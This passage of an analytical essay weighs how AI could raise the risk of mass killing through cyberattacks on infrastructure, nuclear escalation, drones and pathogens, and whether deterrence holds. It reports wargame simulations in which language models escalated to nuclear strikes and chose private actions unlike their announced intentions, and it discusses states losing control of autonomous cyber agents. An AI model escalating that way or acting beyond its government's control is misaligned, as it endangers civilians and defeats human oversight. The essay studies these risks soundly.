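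Such cases miss the deaths that nobody traces to an attack. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, of the University of Minnesota, used statistics to estimate that ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, killed 42 to 67 American hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older people, from 2016 to 2021. That is about ten deaths a year, counting only Medicare patients in the United States.

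A power cut could affect far more people, but the outages caused by cyberattacks so far have been short. The best-known attack, in Ukraine in December 2015, cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours and caused no known deaths. Engineers restored the supply by hand.

Blackouts with causes other than cyberattacks give some idea of how many people a longer one would kill. When the power failed across the north-eastern United States and part of Canada in August 2003, New York City had about 90 more deaths than usual, by one estimate. The city had eight million people and was without power for roughly a day, so the rate was about 11 deaths per million people per day. At that rate, a blackout would have to affect nine million people for ten days to kill a thousand, or a billion people for three months to kill a million.

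The rate would probably rise over time, as hospital generators ran out of fuel and water pumps stopped. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, parts of the island had no power for most of a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 extra deaths by the following February in a population of about 3.3 million, or 900 per million. Even at that rate, a million deaths would require 1.1 billion people in similar conditions. The hurricane also wrecked homes and roads, so the figure overstates the effect of losing power. But Puerto Rico received help from a mainland that still had electricity, and a country whose whole grid had failed might get much less.

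A cyberattack could therefore kill thousands if it cut off a large region for weeks. The hardest part would be making the outage last. Operators can often restart their systems or run them by hand, so the attacker would have to damage equipment that takes months to replace, or keep breaking in again. AI agents would help most with the repeated break-ins, because they are cheap and can run continuously.

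### Military cyber agents

Criminals have little reason to cause a long blackout, but a government at war might have one. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that states will build AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks on their own, and will aim them at electricity, fuel and water supplies. A state could use these agents to coerce others by threatening mass civilian deaths, or to deter invasion. An agent that retaliated automatically if its government fell might discourage an invader, which would appeal to smaller countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons.

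They think such agents could be catastrophic because a program can copy itself and keep going, whereas an autonomous tank stops when it runs out of fuel or ammunition. They worry most that a state would lose control of its own agent, which would be an accident rather than misuse, but they also want governments to keep these agents away from rogue actors. When they wrote, in mid-2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed one. AI tools could already help with every stage of an attack, but they were weakest at the last stage, when the agent must decide for itself how to achieve its aim in a messy real network.

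80,000 Hours thinks cyberwar alone would come nowhere near causing extinction. This is compatible with Dubber and Lazar's view because they use a lower threshold. They place the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed roughly 230,000 people, at the lower end of what they call catastrophic. An attack could meet that standard and still kill far fewer than a million people, let alone cause extinction. At Puerto Rico's death rate, about 250 million people would have to go without reliable power for months for 230,000 to die. One great power might do that to another in a long war, though nothing like it has happened.

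Dubber and Lazar's argument makes it more believable that a state would try such an attack. But one remedy they recommend, backups that work without computers, could greatly reduce the death toll. For example, a town that can run its water pumps by hand is less vulnerable to even a very capable agent.

### Six ways AI could make nuclear war more likely

80,000 Hours worries more about cyberattacks that lead to the use of other weapons. Maas and colleagues include attacks on nuclear command systems among six ways military AI could raise the risk of nuclear war. The table's last column shows who could trigger each one.

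| Route | How it could lead to nuclear war | Who could set it off |
|---|---|---|
| AI in launch decisions | An AI system orders a launch, or selects targets, because of a fault or a false alarm | A cautious state, by accident |
| Faster decisions | Leaders have less time to check a warning, or misjudge what an enemy's AI can do | Cautious states |
| AI in supporting systems | A fault in a power grid, an intelligence system or a weapons transporter disrupts nuclear forces | A cautious state, by accident |
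| Distorted information | False reports and faked images mislead leaders during a crisis | Propagandists, or a third party that wants a war |
| Cyberattacks on nuclear command | A state mistakes a break-in for the start of a nuclear attack, or an intruder causes a launch | Spies who want only information, or a third party that wants a war |
| Weaker second strike, and racing | A state thinks it can disarm its rival, or the rival fears this and fires first; both rush unsafe AI into service | An aggressive state, or a frightened one |

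None of the six requires a bad actor, though a bad actor could exploit distorted information and cyberattacks. A terrorist group that could never build a warhead might try to make two nuclear-armed states fight each other. The attempt would probably fail, because the group would have to deceive at least one government, which would check the information as carefully as time allowed. It would be most likely to work in a crisis, when leaders already expected an attack and had little time to check.

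Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, gives two examples in which nobody intends a nuclear war. In November 1979 a training tape somehow ended up in a live American warning computer and caused a false alarm. An AI system that relied only on sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains the same data. Recognising the mistake required other information. His second example is an AI system with authority to attack the satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming.

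AI could also make nuclear war less likely. 80,000 Hours suggests that better detection of launches could prevent false alarms like the one in 1983. The organization is unsure whether AI will substantially raise the risk of war in the short term.

Even a small increase in the chance of nuclear war would matter, because such a war could kill so many people. If AI raised the yearly chance of a war that kills 100 million people from 0.1 to 0.11 per cent, that would add 10,000 expected deaths a year, the same as either of the two hypothetical threats in the earlier comparison. But only wars that someone provoked or started on purpose would count as AI weaponisation.

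### The King's College simulations

The best-known experiment on AI and nuclear crises comes from King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

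In every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne also built in accidents. When a player took a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell.

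In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), at least one player reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike, meaning a limited strike on a military target. In 76 per cent, at least one player threatened strategic strikes, which would hit cities. Players reached all-out strategic war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lower level and the accident rule raised it. No player picked any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Nuclear-level moves made the opponent back down only a quarter of the time.

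The 95 per cent figure is the share of games in which a player took at least one action at or above the level of a tactical nuclear strike. It is easy to misread as a share of decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), an essay by P. W. Singer, who writes about war and technology, repeats the popular version that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". A game lasted almost 16 turns on average, with two decisions in each turn. Two of the higher actions Payne counted are only threats to attack cities. In three cases, a player made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the share of games with an actual nuclear strike may be a little under 95 per cent.

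A more serious objection is that the game rewarded escalation. The player who took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory won the game. Some scenarios also pushed players towards nuclear use. Payne told both sides in one scenario that failing to strike first meant certain destruction, and in another that their governments faced annihilation and they had to consider "all options". A person who took the game at face value and wanted to win might use nuclear weapons too. All the players were AI models, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more restrained. But Payne cites an earlier comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

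In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that Payne's abstract scenarios offer limited insight into how real crises escalate. He ran hundreds of simulations of more specific conflicts, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, and gave the model military doctrine and historical cases. Nuclear weapons were still used, typically when one side was about to lose the conventional war, but their use usually stayed limited, and most of the wars ended in stalemate or bargaining. These results are closer to Payne's than Keay's criticism suggests, because Payne's models used tactical nuclear weapons readily but also rarely chose all-out war.

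These objections do least to weaken the finding about deadlines. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the whole explanation. But it seems clear that a model that looks restrained in one test can be much less restrained in another, which matters if governments ask models for advice. Newer models may behave differently, as Payne expected.

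### Whether leaders would leave the decision to AI

Singer thinks the attention to such experiments is misplaced, because no government is likely to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. American law calls for a human in the loop, and in 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear war. He puts more weight on politics, arguing that leaders trust their own judgement too much to hand over the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

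He argues that armed forces want AI for other work. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used it to follow moving targets and struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks. Nuclear targets are mostly large, and planners choose them in advance, so AI is less useful there.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built late in the Cold War, is a partial counterexample. As Maas and colleagues describe it, once leaders switched it on in a crisis, it could launch the Soviet arsenal semi-automatically if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. A few people remained involved. Soviet leaders gave up some control because they feared losing the ability to retaliate, and another government with that fear might do the same.

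AI could also influence a leader who would never let it make the decision. Singer thinks it very unlikely that a president would follow a model's advice against his own judgement. But if officers use models to assess a threat or draw up options, the models will have shaped the choice before the president sees it.

Singer expects AI to make people more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, miscalculation and speed. All three could raise the risk even between governments that want to avoid war. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and decide how to respond. He says manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, which rely on AI-enabled guidance, could cut that to less than ten. He would therefore restrict those missiles before worrying about AI with launch authority.

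### Whether an AI lead could defeat a second strike

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s a large lead in AI could let one state destroy another's ability to retaliate. The attacker would have to destroy the other side's silos, submarines and mobile launchers before they fired, and shoot down any missiles that survived. Pimpale thinks the main obstacle has always been cost. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor that can stop it costs $10 million. The defender can then build missiles faster than the attacker can afford to stop them. If AI did most of the design and engineering, the attacker could build interceptors and surveillance satellites much more cheaply, which would give it the cost advantage.

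Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, but in his example the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only bring it down to $1 million, the same as the missile. Even a tenfold cut looks ambitious. At the two American rocket companies he examines, production takes 31 to 51 per cent of spending, and research and administration take the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach tenfold, production costs would also have to fall by 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale gives some reason to think they could fall a lot, since much of the price of specialised parts also pays for design and testing.

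He also assumes the other side's costs stay the same. A rival two years behind would still have AI, and if both sides' costs fell tenfold, missiles would keep their advantage over interceptors. So the argument works only if the lead is large and lasts long enough to build tens of thousands of interceptors.

Submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy. Pimpale expects satellites to find them with radar that detects their surface wakes, or with lasers that reach up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow them. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), an earlier Lawfare article about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, had already questioned whether AI could do this. However good the sensors are, it argues, physics limits how far useful information,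 such as engine noise, can travel through churning seawater. This is a good objection to long-range listening but a weaker one to Pimpale's satellites, which do not rely on sound. However, the wakes show only in certain conditions, and the lasers cannot penetrate cloud.

The attacker also has to succeed against nearly all the submarines at once. If a country has ten at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten is only 60 per cent, assuming the outcomes are independent. If the chance for each is 99 per cent, the chance of destroying all ten is 90 per cent. A single surviving submarine could destroy many cities unless missile defences stopped nearly everything it fired.

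Goldstein and Salib add that nuclear weapons are fairly simple machines that are not connected to networks, so nobody can hack them directly. They concede that an attacker might be able to hack the systems that transmit launch orders. A state that feared this could make its arsenal harder to disable, for example by letting more people order a launch or by building a system like Perimeter. It could also threaten to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. Goldstein and Salib call these measures extraordinarily dangerous because they would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

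So the world could become more dangerous even if a state kept its deterrent. Pimpale also expects trouble long before anyone could carry out a disarming strike. States that expected to fall behind would build more warheads, rely more on launching as soon as their sensors detected an attack, and perhaps sabotage the leader's AI projects, as described in the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A treaty might prevent some of this, but the leading state would have little reason to sign one.

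A government that attempted a disarming strike might not be a bad actor in the sense of intending mass harm to civilians. Pimpale thinks very accurate, low-yield warheads could reduce the deaths from a successful strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to order one. If the strike failed, retaliation could still kill millions.

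## What a weapons programme costs and whether it takes a state

Only a state could attempt the disarming strike that Pimpale describes. Sceptics claim more broadly that mass killing of any kind takes a state's resources. If they are wrong about even one kind of weapon, thousands of actors could be capable of mass killing instead of a few dozen.

Past weapons programmes suggest that a state's money matters less than its territory, factories and control of the police.

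### Four past programmes

| Programme | Years | Cost in 2026 dollars | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (United States) | 1942–1945 | About $35 billion | About 125,000 at its peak | One test explosion and two bombs dropped on cities |
| South African nuclear programme | 1974–1990 | $0.5 billion to $2 billion | Perhaps 1,000 in total | Six bombs, never used and later dismantled |
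| Soviet biological programme | 1973–1992 | About $2.5 billion a year at its peak | 30,000 to 60,000 | Tonnes of anthrax and smallpox, never used in war; a leak in 1979 killed at least 66 people |
| Aum Shinrikyo (Japanese sect) | 1990–1995 | Perhaps $65 million on nerve gas | Perhaps 100 | About 22 deaths from nerve gas, none from biological attacks |

These figures are rough. South Africa's government put the cost of its programme at about 800 million rand, which converts to very different sums depending on the exchange rate and probably leaves out some civilian work that the bomb makers used. The Soviet budget figure comes from Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the programme who left for the United States in 1992. Estimates of Aum's spending vary widely.

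The South African programme suggests that cost is not what limits nuclear weapons to states. Hundreds of companies and more than a thousand individuals could afford $2 billion, but they could not easily get fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains an explosive chain reaction. The Manhattan Project spent over 80 per cent of its money on the plants that made this material, and only about 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. South Africa mined its own uranium and had its own enrichment plant.

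Knowledge stopped being the main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb long ago. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public information, and by 1967 they had a credible design. Iraq spent billions of dollars and employed thousands of people in the 1980s, yet it had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991, mainly because it had not enriched enough uranium.

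So a model that gives excellent advice would remove an obstacle that was already small. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an article on how AI could spread dangerous weapons, likewise argues that AI helps most with weapons whose cost is mostly expertise, and that a nuclear programme would still face the physical costs of enrichment and heavy industry even if expertise were free. AI might eventually make heavy industry much cheaper too, as Pimpale expects, but governments and large companies would benefit first.

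The Soviet biological programme is a poor guide to what a biological attack requires. Its managers wanted tonnes of material for a world war, and the material had to survive storage and delivery by missile. Starting an epidemic would take far less of a contagious pathogen. Aum Shinrikyo is a better comparison because it was a private group that wanted to kill large numbers of people and had the means to try.

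### Why Aum Shinrikyo killed so few

Shoko Asahara founded the sect Aum Shinrikyo in the 1980s and taught that the world was heading for a final war. By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia. Some estimates of its wealth reach $1 billion, or about $2 billion today. Its members included graduates in chemistry, physics and biology, and it built a factory meant to make sarin, a nerve agent, by the tonne.

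The sect's biological work failed completely. According to *AI and Cheap Weapons*, the sect could not tell different natural strains of the botulism bacterium apart, and the anthrax it grew was a vaccine strain. It released some of this material in and around Tokyo, and nobody died. Its sarin attacks killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 14 on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, although impurities had weakened the gas used in Tokyo. The sarin programme cost $65 million, or about $3 million for each person it killed. Aguirre calculated a cost of $400 per death for drones, but calculations like this can leave out most of what goes wrong in practice.

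*AI and Cheap Weapons* concludes that the sect failed for lack of understanding, and that with more technical help its weapons would have been "many orders of magnitude more lethal". The first claim fits the anthrax well, since a competent adviser would have recognised the problem. The second is too strong for the sarin, because better advice would have improved the gas without giving the sect more time. The sect destroyed most of its stock after a newspaper reported on 1 January 1995 that police had found chemical traces near its compound. It made the sarin for the underground attack in a hurry because its leaders expected a police raid, and its method of release was crude.

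Secrecy also limited the expertise Aum could use. It could not hire Japan's best microbiologists, because they would probably have reported it to the police. It had to rely on believers and gave important jobs to loyal members whose training did not quite fit the work. AI could matter most here, because a model running on a group's own computer can answer questions that would otherwise require a specialist, whom the group would have to recruit, convert and trust.

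But Aum was also unusually lucky. Police were reluctant to investigate it because it was a registered religious organisation, and it worked on weapons for about five years before they raided its main compound. A similar group today might have less time. Whether AI makes such a group more dangerous therefore depends partly on whether AI speeds up weapons work more than police have improved at detecting it.

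### What an AI weapons programme needs

Someone who wanted to kill very many people with AI's help would need a model, machines or a laboratory, skilled people, a way to test the weapon, and secrecy. The table shows how hard each would be to get.

| Input | Drones | Contagious pathogen | Cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Easy: small programs that recognise and follow people | Easy: an open-weight chatbot | Easy: an open-weight AI agent |
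| Machines or laboratory | Hard: hundreds of thousands of drones, with explosives | Moderate: an ordinary laboratory, but some controlled materials | Easy: rented computers |
| Skilled people | Moderate: a few programmers, many assemblers | Hard, but AI is making it easier | Moderate for a break-in, hard for lasting damage |
| Testing | Easy for one drone, conspicuous for a swarm | Very hard | Easy for ordinary software, hard for industrial equipment |
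| Secrecy | Hard | Moderate | Easy until the attack begins |

The model, once the input most likely to require a state's money, is now easy to get for all three routes, even though leading models are extremely expensive to make.

### Training a model and running one

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, cost $490 million. Training took about 246 million hours on one type of AI chip, which cost about $2 an hour to rent. Epoch got the same total from the price of the chips, their loss of value during training, and electricity. The inputs rest partly on vague public statements by the developer, so the true figure could be quite different.

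No comparable estimate seems to exist for the newest models. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch's data up to July 2026, puts the most expensive training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023. Our World in Data reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, took about 940 septillion calculations to train, the highest estimate for any model. That is roughly twice Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. At Grok 4's price per calculation, training Astra would have cost a little under $1 billion, though newer chips have probably made each calculation cheaper.

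That figure covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went on the final training of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, data and basic research. Spending has grown a lot since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, it would spend as much in under a year as the whole Manhattan Project cost. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, which is also about what the Manhattan Project cost.

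The chips are also concentrated in a few countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Probably fewer states could train a leading model from scratch on their own territory than have nuclear weapons. If killing with AI required training a leading model, the sceptics' premise would hold, except that the developer might be a company rather than a state.

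But an attacker can download a model that someone else has paid to train. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about three trillion parameters, which compress to roughly 1.5 terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Running it takes a server with eight or more of the best chips, which costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy or about $50 an hour to rent. Renting the server continuously would cost about $36,000 a month, so the price of Grok 4's training run would cover more than a thousand years.

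Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of running AI at a given level of performance has also fallen, by about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued for another year, a month of work at today's standard would cost under $3,000.

Training an AI model has a huge fixed cost, but once the developer publishes the weights, that cost no longer stops others from getting the model. They can copy it, and a copy works as well as the original and leaves the original intact. A nuclear weapons programme has no equivalent, because each bomb needs its own fissile material.

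### How far open-weight models trail

The most capable models are still closed, so people can use them only through the developer's service, where the company can monitor use and refuse requests. Open-weight models reach the same level later, and that delay gives others time to prepare.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's delay as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index of tests. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew because no better open-weight model had appeared since then. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Most of the important releases since 2024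 that Raschka lists were two to six months behind when they came out.

Other measures give similar or longer delays. Epoch AI finds an average delay of four months since January 2026 on its index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on how long a task the models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be more accurate for unfamiliar work, which planning an attack would probably involve a lot of.

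All these studies compare open-weight models with closed ones that the public can use. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. More than three or four months may therefore pass between a company discovering a dangerous ability and everyone being able to download it, which helps if the company uses the time to warn people.

Even ten months is short compared with the time it takes to build public health systems or replace old software. This lag also affects how to interpret the Active Site trial, which tested the best closed models of mid-2025. Even on the longest of these estimates, open-weight models should be well past that level in general ability by the end of 2026, though they might still be weaker in biology if their developers left out the relevant training material.

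### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

Moonshot removed data about cyberattacks from the text and practice exercises it used to train K3.1 Pro, but kept general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is more promising than teaching a model to refuse, because a user who controls the weights can often undo the refusals but would have to teach the model the missing knowledge.

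Removing the material had a modest effect. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained on all the material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks on Moonshot's own hacking test. The released version solved 81 per cent, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 per cent. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

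This is probably because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep and improve. An attacker could also choose another model. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's rival open-weight model scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. One company's restraint does little if others release models as good or better, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

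Removing dangerous knowledge might work better in biology, where that knowledge is more specialised and a model can be very good at most tasks without it. Guerra's proposal to restrict the most dangerous data relies on this. The Kimi test measured only hacking, so its result is not evidence against the proposal.

Z.ai, another Chinese company, took less care. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic conclude that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 has strong hacking abilities but weak safeguards. Anthropic had announced a closed model with similar abilities five months earlier, but gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in the case against open weights, but Epoch's separate measurements broadly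 agree on the timing. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3 at the level closed models reached six or seven months earlier.

### What is scarcest for each route

An AI model for cyberattacks is cheap to get and use. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 broke into a widely used web browser with about $1,000 of computing. A small group could afford many times that amount. For an outage long and widespread enough to kill many people, the hardest things to get are detailed knowledge of the equipment that runs a particular grid or water system and a way to practise on it.

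Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, illustrates how much effort a physically destructive cyberattack can take. Most experts believe the United States and Israel made it, and they reportedly tested it on real centrifuges of the same type. A criminal group planning to attack a power station would not have one to practise on. AI agents could learn some of what they need by exploring the target's network, but their mistakes might alert the operators. A state is still the most likely source of a cyberattack that kills thousands, though a capable group could already disrupt a hospital.

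The scarcest input for drone weapons is the drones themselves, which are needed in very large numbers. Russell, in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, argues that nobody could stop the software from spreading once someone has adapted it for killing, so the only plausible control is on the hardware. He considers large swarms the real threat, and expects small numbers of home-made autonomous drones to be only somewhat worse than the piloted ones terrorists can already use, perhaps raising casualties per attack from tens to hundreds.

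The numbers support his distinction. Killing 100,000 people takes 400,000 drones if a quarter arrive and each of those kills one person. If one worker can assemble and arm ten a day, the job would take a hundred workers 400 days. They would also need storage space for the drones and a supply of explosives, which most governments control much more tightly than motors or cameras. A rich group could pay for all this, but hiding it would be harder, and a group that controlled no territory would probably fail.

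Russell proposes that drone manufacturers check their customers and build in remote shut-off switches, and that governments watch for people who buy components in bulk. These measures would work much better against a group that needs 400,000 drones than against one that needs fifty. He also warns that special-purpose chips could shrink autonomous weapons to a few centimetres, small enough for a million to fit in one shipping container. That would solve the attacker's storage problem, but making a million tiny machines takes a more sophisticated factory than assembling quadcopters does. If a state mass-produced them, though, a group would only have to steal or buy a container of them.

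Skill has been the scarcest input for making a contagious pathogen. *AI and Cheap Weapons* says non-state actors can afford a working laboratory and a starting sample. This makes access sound easier than it is, because a buyer with enough money must still get past DNA screening or into a secure collection. But laboratories are common and have legitimate uses, so a new one attracts little attention. Partly trained people, in the middle of Moulange's curve, are the most likely to overcome the skill barrier with a model's help.

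Testing may be the more lasting obstacle. The Soviet programme ran open-air trials on an island in the Aral Sea. A small group has no such site and could not find out whether a new pathogen spreads among people without releasing it. A known natural pathogen would need less testing, so the difficulty of testing protects more against new designs than against old diseases. A state could do all of this. A group with Aum's money and better advice might manage it, and so might a few trained people, though nobody has shown that they could.

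### Borrowing a state's effort

A group that cannot build a weapon may be able to get one from somebody who can. Aum tried this as well. It recruited members and bought a military-type helicopter in Russia, and one of its leaders wrote a note about the price of a nuclear warhead. It also bought a remote sheep farm in Australia, apparently hoping to mine uranium. It got neither a warhead nor usable uranium. Police have seized smuggled fissile material since the Soviet Union collapsed, but in amounts well short of what is needed for a bomb.

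No government is known to have given a nuclear or biological weapon to terrorists. A government that did so would lose control of the weapon and might be blamed for its use. Supplying drones is less risky, because each one does limited damage and many countries make them. Iran already supplies drones to several armed groups, and Russell cites a *Washington Post* report that Iran's Quds Force has trained militants to modify commercial drones for military use.

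Russell also says that Kargus, the Turkish autonomous drones used in Libya in 2020, had reached non-state actors. The fighters who used them were allied with the government that the United Nations recognised, which weakens the example, but an arms embargo still did not keep the drones out of a civil war. A state sponsor could give a group thousands of drones, so the group would not need a factory, but the attack would then depend on that state's decision.

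Model weights would be easier to steal than weapons, because a thief can copy a file without removing it and the owner may not notice. A terrorist with a stolen copy of a leading model could use it without the developer's monitoring. But if open-weight models are three to ten months behind, that advantage would be temporary, because a similar model would then be available free. Theft matters more for a model that its developer considers too dangerous to release, especially if other companies agree and do not publish an equivalent.

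### Where the premise holds

Building a nuclear weapon still takes a state, or at least material that a state made, and AI has changed this very little. Smaller drone attacks do not need a state, but one that kills 100,000 people takes a state, a state's help or a group that governs territory, because somebody has to make and hide the machines. This could change if armies bought small autonomous weapons by the million and some of them reached other groups.

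The premise has already failed for cyberattacks that break into systems or cause ordinary disruption. It still holds for an outage long enough to kill thousands, because causing one takes industrial knowledge, but better AI agents might acquire that knowledge themselves.

The need for a state is weakening most in biology. Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* places biological weapons and cyberattacks among the near-term dangers, partly because AI lowers the barriers to both, and puts autonomous drones further off. Martin's scores are based on intuition, and the war in Ukraine has since made drones look less distant. But he seems right to put biology near the top, since a contagious pathogen is the only one of these weapons that would not require a large industrial base. The main thing small teams have lacked is expertise, which open-weight models are making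 easier to get every few months. If controls on materials and the difficulty of testing do not stop such teams, the number of actors able to attempt mass killing would no longer depend on the number of states.

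## Whether deterrence would hold back users of AI weapons

Governments have mostly practised deterrence on other states, which are few in number and have capitals that can be targeted in retaliation. If small teams become able to attempt mass killing, the threat of punishment may not deter them, because they could be more numerous and harder to find. Even a state that would never launch a missile might attack with a pathogen or a hacked computer, because it might hope to avoid being identified.

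### When a threat works

A threat of retaliation works only if the victim can find out who attacked. The attacker must also have something to lose, expect the victim to take it away, and know beforehand which act would bring this about. Most of this fits into an inequality. The threat deters an actor when:

**gain < chance of attribution × chance of retaliation × cost suffered**

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack. The chance of retaliation is the chance that the victim hits back once it knows who was responsible. An actor who does not know what the victim will tolerate has to guess that chance and may guess too low.

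Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 100 if the victim retaliated, and the victim retaliates nine times out of ten when it knows who did it. If the victim has a 90 per cent chance of identifying the attacker, the attacker's expected loss is 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81, far more than the gain. If that chance is only 10 per cent, the expected loss is 9, which is less than the gain, so the attack is worthwhile for the attacker.

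In this example, the attacker breaks even when the chance of being identified is about 11 per cent. The victim can therefore deter the attack with a low chance of tracing it, because the punishment is much larger than the gain. If the attack is worth 50 to the attacker, the chance must be at least 56 per cent. If it is worth more than 90, even certain identification will not deter it.

Deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimate of each number, and attackers can be overconfident. False accusations also weaken deterrence, because a regime that expects punishment whether or not it attacks has less reason to hold back.

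The inequality leaves out the possibility that the attack fails. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two ways to deter an attacker: making the consequences unacceptable, or showing that the attack is unlikely to achieve its aim. Strategists call the second "deterrence by denial", and multiplying the gain by the chance of success adds it to the inequality. If defences halve that chance in the example, the expected gain falls from 10 to 5, so the expected cost of 9 that poor detectives could impose is now enough to deter the attacker. Vaccines, nets over streets and hand-operated water pumps can therefore discourage attacks as well as limit the damage.

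### How easily the victim could identify the attacker

Nuclear missiles come closest to meeting all the conditions for deterrence. Satellites detect the launch within minutes, the trajectory shows where the missile came from, and every government has a fair idea of what retaliation would follow. A nuclear bomb hidden in a lorry would be harder to trace.

In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press asked whether a government could avoid blame for a nuclear attack by giving the bomb to a terrorist group. They studied a decade of ordinary terrorist attacks and found that investigators traced about three-quarters of those that killed at least 100 people to the culprits. For attacks on the United States or a major ally that killed at least ten, the figure was 36 out of 37. Larger attacks are investigated more thoroughly, so the culprits should be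 easier to identify after an attack that killed thousands than after one that killed three. These findings are probably the best evidence that mass killers seldom remain anonymous. But most of those attacks used bombs or guns, which leave a crime scene, and terrorist groups often claim such attacks.

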